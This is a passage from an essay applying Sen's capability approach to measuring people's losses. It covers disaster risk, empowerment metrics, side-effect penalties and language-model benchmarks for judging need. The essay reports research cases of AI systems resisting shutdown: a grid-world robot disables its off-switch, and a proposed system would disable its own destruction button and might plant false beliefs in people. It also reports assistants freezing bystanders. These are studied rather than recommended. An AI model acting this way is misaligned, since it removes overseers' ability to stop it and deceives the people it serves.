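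The evidence about which disadvantages are corrosive is thin. Wolff and de-Shalit drew on 98 interviews with disadvantaged people and those who work with them, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They used pilot interviews to refine their concepts and a third series to check their conclusions from the second. Their questions were open-ended to get people to think philosophically about what matters in life, and interviewees could comment on the proposed list of functionings. Wolff and de-Shalit acknowledge that the interviews produced no statistically significant results.

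Interviews like these are a sensible way to find out which losses people consider important. Wolff and de-Shalit argue, for example, that the list should include doing good to others, which would make Ruth's job worth more to her than the wages it pays. But interviews cannot establish what causes what. Wolff leaves that to social scientists, and he and de-Shalit say they only "speculated" that having supportive friends is fertile.

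Disadvantages can occur together without one causing another. If bad housing and ill health both result from low income, repairing the housing may do little for anyone's health. To estimate Δ*p* for Ruth, we would therefore need to follow people who lost their transport or their jobs and compare them with similar people who kept theirs.

People can also suffer from a risk before anything happens. Wolff compares two workers with the same pay, one on a permanent contract and one on temporary contracts. Even if the second is never out of work, she may worry constantly, pay for insurance, and put off plans that require borrowing. The worry and the postponed plans are losses in the present, so we should count them in full rather than multiply them by the chance of the feared event. Wolff thinks that being at risk makes people worse off even if they never know about it, but he accepts that this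 is controversial. Steps to reduce one risk can create another. The honey gatherers of Bengal, an example Wolff takes from Sen, risk being killed by tigers to feed their families.

### Disaster risk as lost capability

Murphy and Gardoni apply the capability approach to floods, earthquakes and other hazards. They define risk as the probability that people's capabilities will be reduced. An analyst selects a few capabilities, chooses an indicator for each, and predicts their levels after hazards of different magnitudes. The probability of falling below some level is then

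*P*(below) = sum over magnitudes *m* of *P*(below | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a moderate flood in a given year and a 1% chance of a severe one. A resident has a 5% chance of losing adequate shelter in a moderate flood and a 60% chance in a severe one. Her risk is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.011, or 1.1% a year.

In their 2007 paper, Murphy and Gardoni compare the predicted levels with two thresholds, one acceptable and one tolerable. For shelter, the acceptable level is an adequate permanent home. The tolerable level is lower and includes temporary housing during the emergency. People may fall below the acceptable level only temporarily and reversibly, so living in temporary housing for years is not tolerable. Even a single night without shelter is below the tolerable level. Democratic institutions would set both thresholds and the maximum probability of falling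 below them.

Murphy and Gardoni first add up the levels of all the capabilities and compare the total with a single threshold. They then point out that a surplus in one capability can hide a shortfall in another. Suppose the acceptable level is 5 for both health and shelter, so the combined threshold is 10. Someone with 9 for health and 2 for shelter passes with a total of 11. They therefore suggest requiring every capability to meet its own threshold instead. This version is better for identifying people who need help, and it requires no weights.

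In their 2010 paper, Murphy and Gardoni correct a different problem. They acknowledge that the Hazard Impact Index, which they had proposed as a measure of lost capabilities, measured achieved functionings instead. The distinction hardly matters in the days after a disaster, because almost nobody without shelter has chosen to go without it. It matters more in the longer term, when some people might have moved or changed jobs by choice.

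Murphy and Gardoni estimate what a person could do from what similar people have done. They group people by characteristics such as age, gender and socioeconomic status and calculate a combined score for each member of the group. The average score indicates the quality of the options open to everyone in the group, and the standard deviation indicates the range of those options. They interpret a wide spread as a sign of inequality for functionings that almost everyone wants, such as shelter, and as a sign of freedom for other functionings.

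That interpretation is risky. If half of a group travel widely and half stay at home, they may all be free to choose, or half of them may have no transport. Murphy and Gardoni recommend repeating the analysis with different groupings, but the method still gives everyone in a group the same estimate, so it is more useful for towns than for individuals. If Ruth and Karl's sister are the same age and equally well off, they could be in the same group, and the estimate would then include journeys that Ruth cannot make.

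Later work has concentrated on prediction. *A Reliability‐Based Capability Approach* (Tabandeh, Gardoni and Murphy, 2018) developed probabilistic models to predict the level of each functioning after a hazard. *Societal Risk and Resilience Analysis* (Tabandeh, Gardoni and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the loss of infrastructure such as water, power and transport, which people rely on for many functionings at once.

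### Comfortable people and very costly needs

If a decision leaves everyone above every threshold, the threshold rule counts no loss, however much capability people lose. The measure "years of sufficient capability" has the same weakness. A concert pianist who loses some movement in one hand can still dress, cook, drive and earn a living, so neither measure counts her loss. The size rule does count it, but as a small loss if the index covers only general abilities such as using one's hands.

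We could instead use the pianist's own priorities to measure her loss. This makes good sense when we ask what a change does to her life, but we would also have to count a man's loss of his opera box as large if he is devastated by it. It may be better to describe the capability differently. If the index includes being able to do the work one has trained for, the pianist and a bus driver whose eyesight fails have both lost most of that ability, while the man who lost his opera box has not.

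Needs that are very expensive to meet cause the opposite difficulty, because someone can be extremely deprived and still gain little from help. Suppose Yusuf has a rare illness, and treatment would raise him from 0.10 to 0.13 on the index. The same money would raise each of a hundred other people from 0.3 to 0.5. If refused help, Yusuf would lose 0.03 and each of the others would lose 0.2. Giving extra weight to the worse off narrows this gap but does not close it. With √*v*, his loss is 0.04 and each of theirs is 0.16.

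A rule that always favours the worst-off person would give the money to Yusuf. Sen objected to the utility version of this rule, known as *leximin*, because it ignores how much people gain or lose. For two people, leximin ranks the positions (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1), even though moving to (3, 2) means the first person loses 1 in one case and 7 in the other. Wolff adds that a society with scarce resources is unlikely to bring everyone up to a decent level in every functioning, so it has to set priorities.

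Yusuf's deprivation is still large. Refusing the treatment changes his life only a little, but cutting his carer's hours might take away most of what he has left. A decision-maker therefore needs to know both his level of deprivation and the size of the change.

### Many small losses against a severe one

Suppose keeping Ruth's bus would mean cutting another service that many commuters like Karl use, and each of them would lose as much as he did. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ruth loses 0.5 and each commuter loses 0.033. If we simply add up the losses, 16 commuters outweigh her. If we measure the losses with √*v* instead, it takes 22. Giving extra weight to the worse off raises the number needed, but enough commuters can still outweigh her. Under the threshold rule, no number of commuters can outweigh her, because none of them crosses a threshold.

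Sen reports a proof that a ranking cannot give a worse-off person priority over one better-off person without also giving them priority over several. The proof applies to rankings that cover every possible pattern of utilities and compare two situations using only the utilities in them. For such rankings, priority over one person implies full leximin.

Suppose one person is at 1 and three others are at 10. First, we raise the worst-off person to 1.1 and lower one of the others to 2. Only one better-off person loses, so the compromise requires us to approve the change. We then repeat the step with the second and the third, raising the worst-off person by 0.1 each time. The worst-off person has now gained 0.3 and the three others have each lost 8. If we approved every step, we have to approve the result, although the compromise was supposed to avoid overriding several people for the sake of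 one.

Another option is to ignore any loss smaller than, say, a tenth of the largest loss at stake. The commuters' losses would not then count against Ruth's. But this creates a new jump at the cutoff, since losses just above it would count in full. And if a council makes thirty such decisions, each taking 0.033 from the same commuters, it could leave them with almost nothing without ever counting their losses.

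### Pain that removes no option

A man has a painful dental procedure without anaesthetic, and an hour later he can do everything he could do before. If capabilities are only opportunities for activities, he has lost nothing, which is plainly wrong.

Capability theorists can answer by including freedom from pain among the functionings, as Nussbaum does when she lists the ability to avoid needless pain. For that hour, every combination of functionings open to the man included severe pain, so his capability set did shrink. Robeyns also allows a capability theory to count achieved functionings directly, so it can count the pain without deciding how the pain affected his options. Sen left room for people's joys and sufferings when he rejected welfarism.

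If pain counts, we need to ask people how they feel, and some of them will have adapted to it. We can't dismiss Karl's anger because he still gets to work. It belongs in the comparison as a real but fairly small loss, alongside whatever distress Ruth feels. But we should not use either person's feelings to measure the value of a job or a visit to the clinic.

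## Measures of lost options in AI research

It was hard to work out what Ruth could no longer do after the council closed her bus route. Machine-learning researchers have tried to make robots and software assistants account for such losses by tracking which options their actions open or close. The researchers' formulas resemble capability sets, though most of these researchers don't cite Sen.

Researchers usually test the formulas in *grid worlds*, simulated boards on which characters move one square at a time. A *state* is a full description of the board, including where everybody is. Suppose Mei is in a room of eight squares, next to a second room of the same size. A robot closes a heavy door between the rooms. The robot can reopen the door, but Mei can't.

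### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much someone's actions can influence what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, partly to give artificial agents a goal when they have no particular task. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

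The formula is

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

where *A* is a person's action or sequence of actions and *S*′ is the later state as she perceives it. *I* is *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the later state. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do and not on what she does. If every action has one certain result, *E* is simply log₂ of the number of states she can reach. Given enough steps, Mei can reach 16 squares with the door open and eight with it closed, so her empowerment falls from 4 bits to 3.

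In an early test, Klyubin and his colleagues calculated empowerment over five steps for every position in a 10 × 10 maze. The values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means an agent could reach 11 squares from the worst position and 46 from the best.

### Penalties for closing off options

Another line of work began with the problem of robots causing damage that their designers hadn't thought to forbid. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way. Designers can't list every such accident in advance, so they subtract a general penalty from the reward when the robot closes off options.

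Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed one such penalty. Let *R*(*x*; *s*) be how easily the robot can get from state *x* to state *s*. It is 1 if the robot is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and lower the longer the journey takes. If *x* is the present state, *b* is a baseline state and *N* is the number of states, the *relative reachability* penalty is

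*d* = (1/*N*) × the sum over all states *s* of max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0)

Suppose a small grid has 40 states and we ignore travel time. The penalty is 0.05 if pushing a box sideways puts two states out of reach, and 0.75 if pushing it into a corner puts 30 out of reach. A cruder rule, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, would penalize all irreversible actions equally, whether the robot broke one vase or a hundred.

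The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to take the sushi away, because the starting state cannot be restored once the customer eats it. Another possible baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted. Under that baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may later put it back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and following the effects of both forward in time. Measuring what people lose when a clinic closes also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

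Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. In *attainable utility preservation*, the designer gives the robot some extra goals that it need not pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the most reward it could obtain for extra goal *i* if it first takes action *a*, and *Q*ᵢ(0) the most it could obtain if it first does nothing. Its adjusted reward is

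*R*(*a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(0)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(0)

where *R*(*a*) is the reward for its actual task and *λ* sets how cautious it should be. Suppose there are three extra goals, worth 10, 8 and 6 if the robot waits, and 10, 4 and 2 if it pushes a box into a corner. The changes add up to 8 out of 24. With *λ* = 0.67, a reward of 1 for finishing the task shrinks to 0.78, so a slightly longer route that leaves the box free may be better.

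The extra goals can be random, and in grid-world tests five were enough to prevent side effects that none of them described. The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown, which lets it achieve more of everything. In one test, a robot with the simplest version of the penalty still disabled its off-switch, because the penalty compared the two choices only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

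*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to large, randomly generated worlds, where a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the fixed *λ* with one that adjusts during use, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

Both penalties measure the robot's options, so they poorly reflect what people lose. When the robot closes the door on Mei, she loses half of the places she could go. But the robot can reopen the door, so every state stays within its reach and the penalty is close to zero.

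### Assistants that expand a person's options

Other researchers have applied these measures to the person an assistant is helping, so that the assistant doesn't have to guess what she wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used a simplified form of empowerment to help real people control a simulated vehicle.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an agent to maximise the number of states another agent could reach, for example by opening a door for it.

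Calculating empowerment is difficult in larger worlds. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made it easier with *effective empowerment*, which uses the actions a person actually tends to take instead of the maximum over all the ways she could act. They tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program imitating the human cook:

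| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's goal | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Their assistant scored highest in all three kitchens. The comparison was weak, though, since neither of the other two methods clearly did better than an assistant that moved at random.

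Switching to actual behaviour also changes what the formula measures. Mutual information can't be larger than the uncertainty about a person's actions. If Mei always does the same thing, her effective empowerment is zero however many doors are open, and closing a door she never uses doesn't change it. Researchers who survey achieved functionings instead of capabilities likewise miss the loss of options that people don't use.

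In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They cut existing programs at random points and trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability, estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold. This teaches the assistant to fill in the obvious parts and leave the programmer to decide what comes next. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. The assistant learns to write the first three, which have a combined probability of 0.86, and to stop before the fourth.

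This method raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained in a more standard way. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try two assistants without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would enjoy using the empowering one more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But the other assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long, so some participants may simply have preferred short ones. Predictability is also only a rough stand-in for empowerment, because a variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

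### When helping one person costs another

These assistants each had one person to help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off.

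| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant kept freezing the bystander, probably because his movements interfered with its predictions about the user. The empowerment calculation already treated the bystander's moves as random, so freezing him brought less benefit.

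The random baseline affects what these figures mean. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner and the assistant left it there because the user never needed that square. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed him, although he lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The percentages also don't show how large the losses were.

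One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but users achieved less. Using a plain sum also requires deciding whether the two people's options should count equally.

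### A rule for whole populations

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that covers many people. For each person, they list possible goals and estimate the probability *V* that she would achieve each one if she tried. Her effective number of options is

*X* = the sum over all goals of *V*²

and her power is log₂ *X*. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives *X* = 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives only 4 × (½)² = 1.

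At any moment, the system should try to minimise the sum of 1/*X* over all people. This strongly favours people with few options. Suppose Ruth has two options and Karl has 16. The sum is then 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625. Giving Ruth a third option lowers it by 0.167, while giving Karl unlimited options would lower it by only 0.0625. The system should also take into account how the sum will develop over time and try to avoid large swings.

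Heitzig and Potham chose this rule to protect a person's last choice. If Ruth and Karl have two options each, the sum is 1. Leaving Ruth with one option makes her term 1, so nothing the system gives Karl can make up for it. But this protection can fail when there are more people. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one option from Ruth and raising the other two people to five each lowers the sum to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement.

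*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) names Sen's capability approach as an inspiration and shows how to strengthen the protection. If the rule raises 1/*X* to the power *ξ*, no gain to 2^*ξ* − 1 other people who start with two options each can outweigh the loss of someone's last choice. With *ξ* = 10, that is 1,023 people. Gains to a larger group can still outweigh the loss, and as *ξ* grows, the rule comes closer to always favouring the worst-off person, with the difficulties that Sen found in leximin.

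The only experiment so far had one human, so it could not test the rule for combining results across people. In a grid world, a locked door stood between the human and part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out in theory what such a system would do in other situations. It would sometimes ask people to confirm irreversible commands, and it would usually let them pause it. But it would generally disable a button for destroying it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them to coordinate. They say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's total power. But they also say that their formula almost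 certainly doesn't capture everything important about power, which this defence requires.

### How close these measures come to capabilities

None of the measures gives more weight to valuable options. Mei loses one bit whether the second room contains a clinic or brooms. Heitzig and Potham state as an axiom that a person's power may depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on what they are. Their rule therefore has the same flaw as counting options, which ranked two sewer shifts above a nursing job. In an example from Myers and colleagues, having a child leaves a family less free to travel, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent the birth. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could learn what people want and weight the goals accordingly, but it would then give little weight to anything people had learned not to want.

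Conversion factors fit into these measures much better. To calculate empowerment, a program needs a model of what each person's actions achieve, and this model serves much the same purpose as Sen's conversion functions. The heavy door counts as an obstacle for Mei but not for the robot because the model includes her strength. Heitzig and Potham's version can also include social norms, habits and mistakes. In one of their examples, a person who makes occasional errors chooses from a menu of *k* options. Her power is greatest at about *k* = e^*β* − 1, where *β* measures how reliably she picks what she wants. If *β* is 2, the best menu has about six options, and a menu of fifty would give her less power than a menu of two. But somebody has to supply the facts about each person, which are as hard for a programmer to find as for an interviewer.

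Bits are a common unit for comparing people, but the number of bits depends on how finely the designer divides the world. If a model lists 1,000 attainable goals for Karl and 100 for Ruth, Karl appears to have 3.3 bits more power, even if the only difference is that someone described his life in more detail. Turner and colleagues similarly criticise empowerment for depending too much on how the designer encodes the available actions. Even with identical lists, treating every goal as equal imposes one set of weights on everyone, as an index with uniform weights does.

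Trivial options also make the measures easy to game. Suppose the robot shuts Mei out of the second room and gives her a lamp that can be red or green. She can now reach eight squares with the lamp in either colour, or 16 states, so her empowerment is back to 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure would avoid this only if the designer had left the lamp out of the list of goals. They also warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world, in which people seem more powerful than they are. Partly for such reasons, they designed their system to favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

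### Does following people's intentions erode their agency?

An assistant that tries to do what its user wants is called *intent-aligned*. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that telling such an assistant which options to keep is not enough to protect them, because a capable system could influence what people want. It could do this without lying or coercion, and people might not notice, because their sense of being in control is unreliable. The paper therefore calls for research on how to preserve agency directly. The argument resembles Sen's objection to judging deprivation by satisfaction: if a system can change what people want, they can get what they want and still have lost something.

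A defender of intent alignment can reply that most people want to stay in control of their lives, so a system that understood their wishes would protect that control. This is a good reply as long as people keep wanting control. Delegation can also be a sensible use of freedom. Someone who lets an assistant do her tax return may lose the skill but gain a free weekend, and an assistant that refused in order to protect her agency would be paternalistic. It matters more whether she could take the task back, or give it to someone else, if she changed her mind.

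Evidence from actual use is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a large number of conversations with AI assistants and found severe potential for disempowerment in only a small percentage of them. Because so many people use assistants, this still amounts to thousands of potentially disempowering conversations every day. The study warns that training assistants to please users in the short term may undermine their long-term empowerment, though it also expects assistants to empower people greatly in many cases. It recommends interviewing users and following them over several sessions, which would help show whether small effects add up.

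Looking beyond a user's intentions is easier to justify when other people are affected. Yang and colleagues' goal-inferring assistants often reduced bystanders' options without changing what anybody wanted.

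## Could an AI system judge people's losses by capabilities

In a grid world, a program can list every square a bystander could reach before and after an assistant moves a box. No such list exists for Ruth, who lost her job and her medical appointments when the council closed her bus route. To compare her loss with Karl's, an AI system would have to do five things:

1. Find the people whom the closure affects.
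2. Estimate what each of them does now, and the conversion factors that determine what else they could do.
3. Predict what the closure would change.
4. Apply a list of capabilities and a set of weights to the changes.
5. Rank the losses, and leave pairs unranked where the evidence or the weights don't settle the order.

Software already does parts of this work, and shrinking budgets are a reason to expect it to do more. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests a model of how people allocate humanitarian aid, reports that such aid from governments fell by 35.8%. In its 2026 appeal, the UN counts 239 million people in need and aims to help 135 million of them. *AllotNet* argues that nobody can set priorities by hand at that scale. It also warns that cold cost-effectiveness calculations can lead to the conclusion that the most vulnerable people are not worth helping, as in the case of Yusuf, whose treatment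 costs a great deal and helps him only a little.

### Finding the people affected

People who use a service directly are the easiest to find. London and Heidari (2023) point out in *Beneficent Intelligence* that an AI system can also affect people who never use it and may not know it exists, such as a job applicant whom a screening program rejects. A bus route can likewise affect people who don't normally ride it. Ticket records would show Karl if he pays by card, but they would miss a passenger who pays cash and the cyclist who relied on the bus only as a backup. A system that relied on these records would in effect give both a loss of zero, and more accurate estimates at the later steps would not correct this.

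### Estimating poverty from phones and satellites

The best-known attempt to estimate deprivation by machine comes from Togo. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government's emergency cash programme, Novissi, used machine learning and mobile phone data to decide whom to pay. Aiken and colleagues evaluated the method in 2022. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, compares its accuracy in rural areas with that of simply choosing the poorest places:

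| Method | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 0.70 |
| Choosing prefectures | 0.64 |
| Choosing cantons | 0.59 |

The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen eligible person as poorer than a randomly chosen ineligible one, so tossing a coin would score 0.5. The phone method therefore put about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. It wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer people than the geographic methods, so most of the exclusion errors remained. This was a useful gain for an emergency programme, but the method's ranking is weak evidence for deciding between two particular people. According to a later study in Afghanistan, phone data would also miss households without phones, which may be the most marginalised.

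Satellite images cover everyone, but less precisely. Models trained on them can estimate a neighbourhood's wealth where surveys are scarce. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) finds that these estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, and that officials who ignore the uncertainty can make the wrong decisions. Tests of the maps also tend to be narrow. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) measures how well the maps identify the poorest areas, and notes that this is different from finding eligible households or measuring how much a programme helps them.

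Both methods mainly estimate resources. A satellite image may show a tin roof, but not the parasite that keeps Joel undernourished or the husband who forbids his wife to work. A neighbourhood estimate would also give Ruth the same score as the people next door.

### Inferring what a person can do

Language models can use a different kind of evidence, which is what people write about themselves. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, tested whether models can infer Sen's conversion factors from such writing. They wrote 400 requests for help from imaginary people, based on conditions that human rights organisations had documented in more than 80 regions. The messages never state the main obstacle. In one, an Afghan girl writes about watching her twin brother leave for school each morning, without mentioning that the law bars her from secondary school. In a sample of 200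 messages, the clues were enough for people who knew the regions to recognise the situation correctly in 94.5% of cases.

Fifteen models answered all 400 messages, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored all the answers from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for recommending something the person could do, and the second score was 24% lower on average. Some models told a Pakistani child in debt bondage at a brick kiln to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness. The gap was only 5% for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for its recommendations. No model averaged more than 3.1 for the safety of its advice.

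This is fairly encouraging for step 2, because the best models inferred a good deal from a single short message. But a system that recognises an obstacle and then ignores it will overstate people's options. For example, it might recognise that Ruth uses a wheelchair and still assume she can take a taxi.

Designers can build the same mistake into a system before anyone uses it. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) recommends that designers ask which conversion factors people must have to benefit from a tool. It discusses an American algorithm that used health care spending to predict medical need and rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of need among people who can get care, but someone who can't get care spends little no matter how ill she is. Her deprivation then makes her look healthy, much as adaptation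 makes a deprived person look satisfied.

Ratti and Graves propose an audit in four steps. Developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages and discuss changes with the developers. In an imaginary programme that delivers meals to people with diabetes, the auditors might notice that the plan assumes everyone has a freezer and a microwave. They would also ask why some test results are missing, since one patient may have no transport to the clinic while another monitors herself carefully at home. The audit can reveal who a system will misjudge, but it doesn't measure any individual's loss.

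### Predicting what a decision changes

A system with an accurate picture of Ruth's life would still have to predict what happens to her without the bus. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tested language models on predicting households' economic behaviour. The leading models did well overall, but they systematically overestimated how strongly households respond to policies. They also systematically predicted the most common decision more often than households made it. GPT-6 Astra predicted the most common outcome for every household in five of the nine tasks that involved choosing a category.

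The second error is especially harmful when a few people bear most of the loss. Suppose 95 of 100 passengers can switch to another bus and five cannot. A model that predicts everyone will switch is right 95% of the time but misses all five people who lose most. Similarly, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models understate how much people's wellbeing varies, though they largely preserve its relation to social and economic circumstances.

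A council could reduce the problem by using the model to find passengers who might have no alternative, then having staff telephone them. A false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary phone call.

### Whose list and whose weights

*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) argues that researchers who try to make algorithms fair usually measure the wrong thing. They distribute a resource, such as accurate predictions or access to a test, and assume that everyone can benefit from it. But an online recruitment test gives a blind applicant no opportunity if it doesn't work with her screen reader.

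Lundgard would measure capabilities instead, through a process adapted from Murphy and Gardoni's work on disasters. The people affected help choose the relevant capabilities, and each capability gets one or more indicators. The designers may convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them, but can also keep written testimony as it is. They redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, and then raise the baseline. For the recruitment test, the capabilities might include finishing the test without difficulty and being able to contact a human recruiter.

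The process gives the people affected a say that few algorithms offer. Lundgard accepts that it may be slow, that participants may disagree or undervalue what they have never had, and that the result may leave some people unranked. If the designers average the indicators, as Lundgard suggests they might, they should still check each one against its own baseline.

A language model that receives no list or weights will use whatever priorities it picked up in training. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had four commercial models divide a social budget among 12 areas in Spain and Germany. The models showed the same bias in both countries, plausibly because they followed how prominent topics are in public debate rather than what these states spend. Actual budgets aren't necessarily right, but nobody chose the models' priorities. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026)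 compared three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey evidence from ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than local values, with the largest gap in Nigeria, but in Japan it was less individualist.

Models also use shortcuts to judge need. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), some models that had to choose between otherwise identical academic requests favoured the person from the poorer country, though the direction of the bias depended on the model. Favouring the poorer country is a defensible way to break a tie, but it would put a wealthy applicant from a poor country ahead of a poor applicant from a rich one.

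Human judgements of need are not a safe standard either. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) presents competing requests for financial aid that differ in the cause of the hardship, the type of need, and the person's race and gender. It asks whether models should copy people's tendency to penalise those whose need results from addiction or their own mistakes. Under a capability measure, the cause of a loss would not affect its size. Ruth's loss is the same whether she uses a wheelchair because of an illness or because she once drove recklessly. Anyone who thinks the cause should affect her claim to help needs a separate argument for that.

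Even with a list of capabilities, a model needs a rule for whether to favour the people who are worst off or those who would gain most from help. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two homeless households should get intensive housing support. When the models were given only predictions of who would become homeless again, all but one tended to choose the household at lower risk. By contrast, American homelessness services currently give priority to the most vulnerable households.

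### Rankings that go round in circles

Pokharel and colleagues also had two models rank real households in St. Louis by comparing them in pairs. Each model ranked single adults, families and young people separately, and did so twice. The correlation between a model's two rankings of the same group was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the scores the city's services used.

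Both results should be discounted somewhat. To keep the data confidential, the researchers ran small models on their own computers, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest current systems. Each ranking used a different random 40% of the possible pairs, which explains some of the variation. The official scores are also a poor standard, and they barely predicted which families and young people received intensive help. Still, it's worrying that leaving a question blank was among the strongest influences on several of the rankings.

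Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separated two kinds of inconsistency. A model may give different rankings on different runs, or it may contradict itself within a run by placing household A above B, B above C, and C above A. They measured the second kind with a coefficient from the 1940s:

*ζ* = 1 − *T*/*T*ₘₐₓ

Here *T* is the number of circular triples and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible number. With many households, *ζ* is close to 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of circular triples. If 5% of triples are circular, *ζ* is about 0.8. If a judge decided each comparison by coin toss, about a quarter of triples would be circular and *ζ* would be about 0.

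Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models on homelessness data and on records from a hospital emergency department. Llama's judgments contained the fewest contradictions in all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run, but its judgments contained the most contradictions in three of the four. A ranking can therefore be stable even when many of the judgments behind it are contradictory, because an algorithm has to break every circle of contradictory judgments to produce a ranking. A household's place then depends partly on how the algorithm breaks these circles, which the researchers regard as unfair treatment even if no group does worse than another.

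The system could instead report the circle and leave A, B and C unranked. It could treat uncertain estimates the same way. If Ruth's loss is between 4 and 6 points, another passenger's is between 3 and 5, and Karl's is between 0.1 and 0.8, the system can put Karl last and report that it can't rank the other two. The council would then know which two people it needs to learn more about.

### Two conditions for a permissible decision

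London and Heidari give the most precise version of the capability approach to AI. They start from Sen's capability set *Q* and choose a minimum level for each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. *Q*\* contains the combinations in *Q* that meet every minimum. A function *v* represents a person's own goals by giving each combination a separate value for each goal. *M* contains her best available lives, the combinations that no other option beats by those values.

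A decision is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. If *Q*\* contained anything before the decision, it still does afterwards.
2. For every life in *M*, the person still has an option that is at least as good for each of her goals.

The first condition would capture the problem of the single parent who can earn enough or care for the children but not both, because it requires one combination that meets all the minimums. It also distinguishes Ruth, who fell below a minimum of 5 for mobility, work and medical care, from Karl, who stayed above it in all three.

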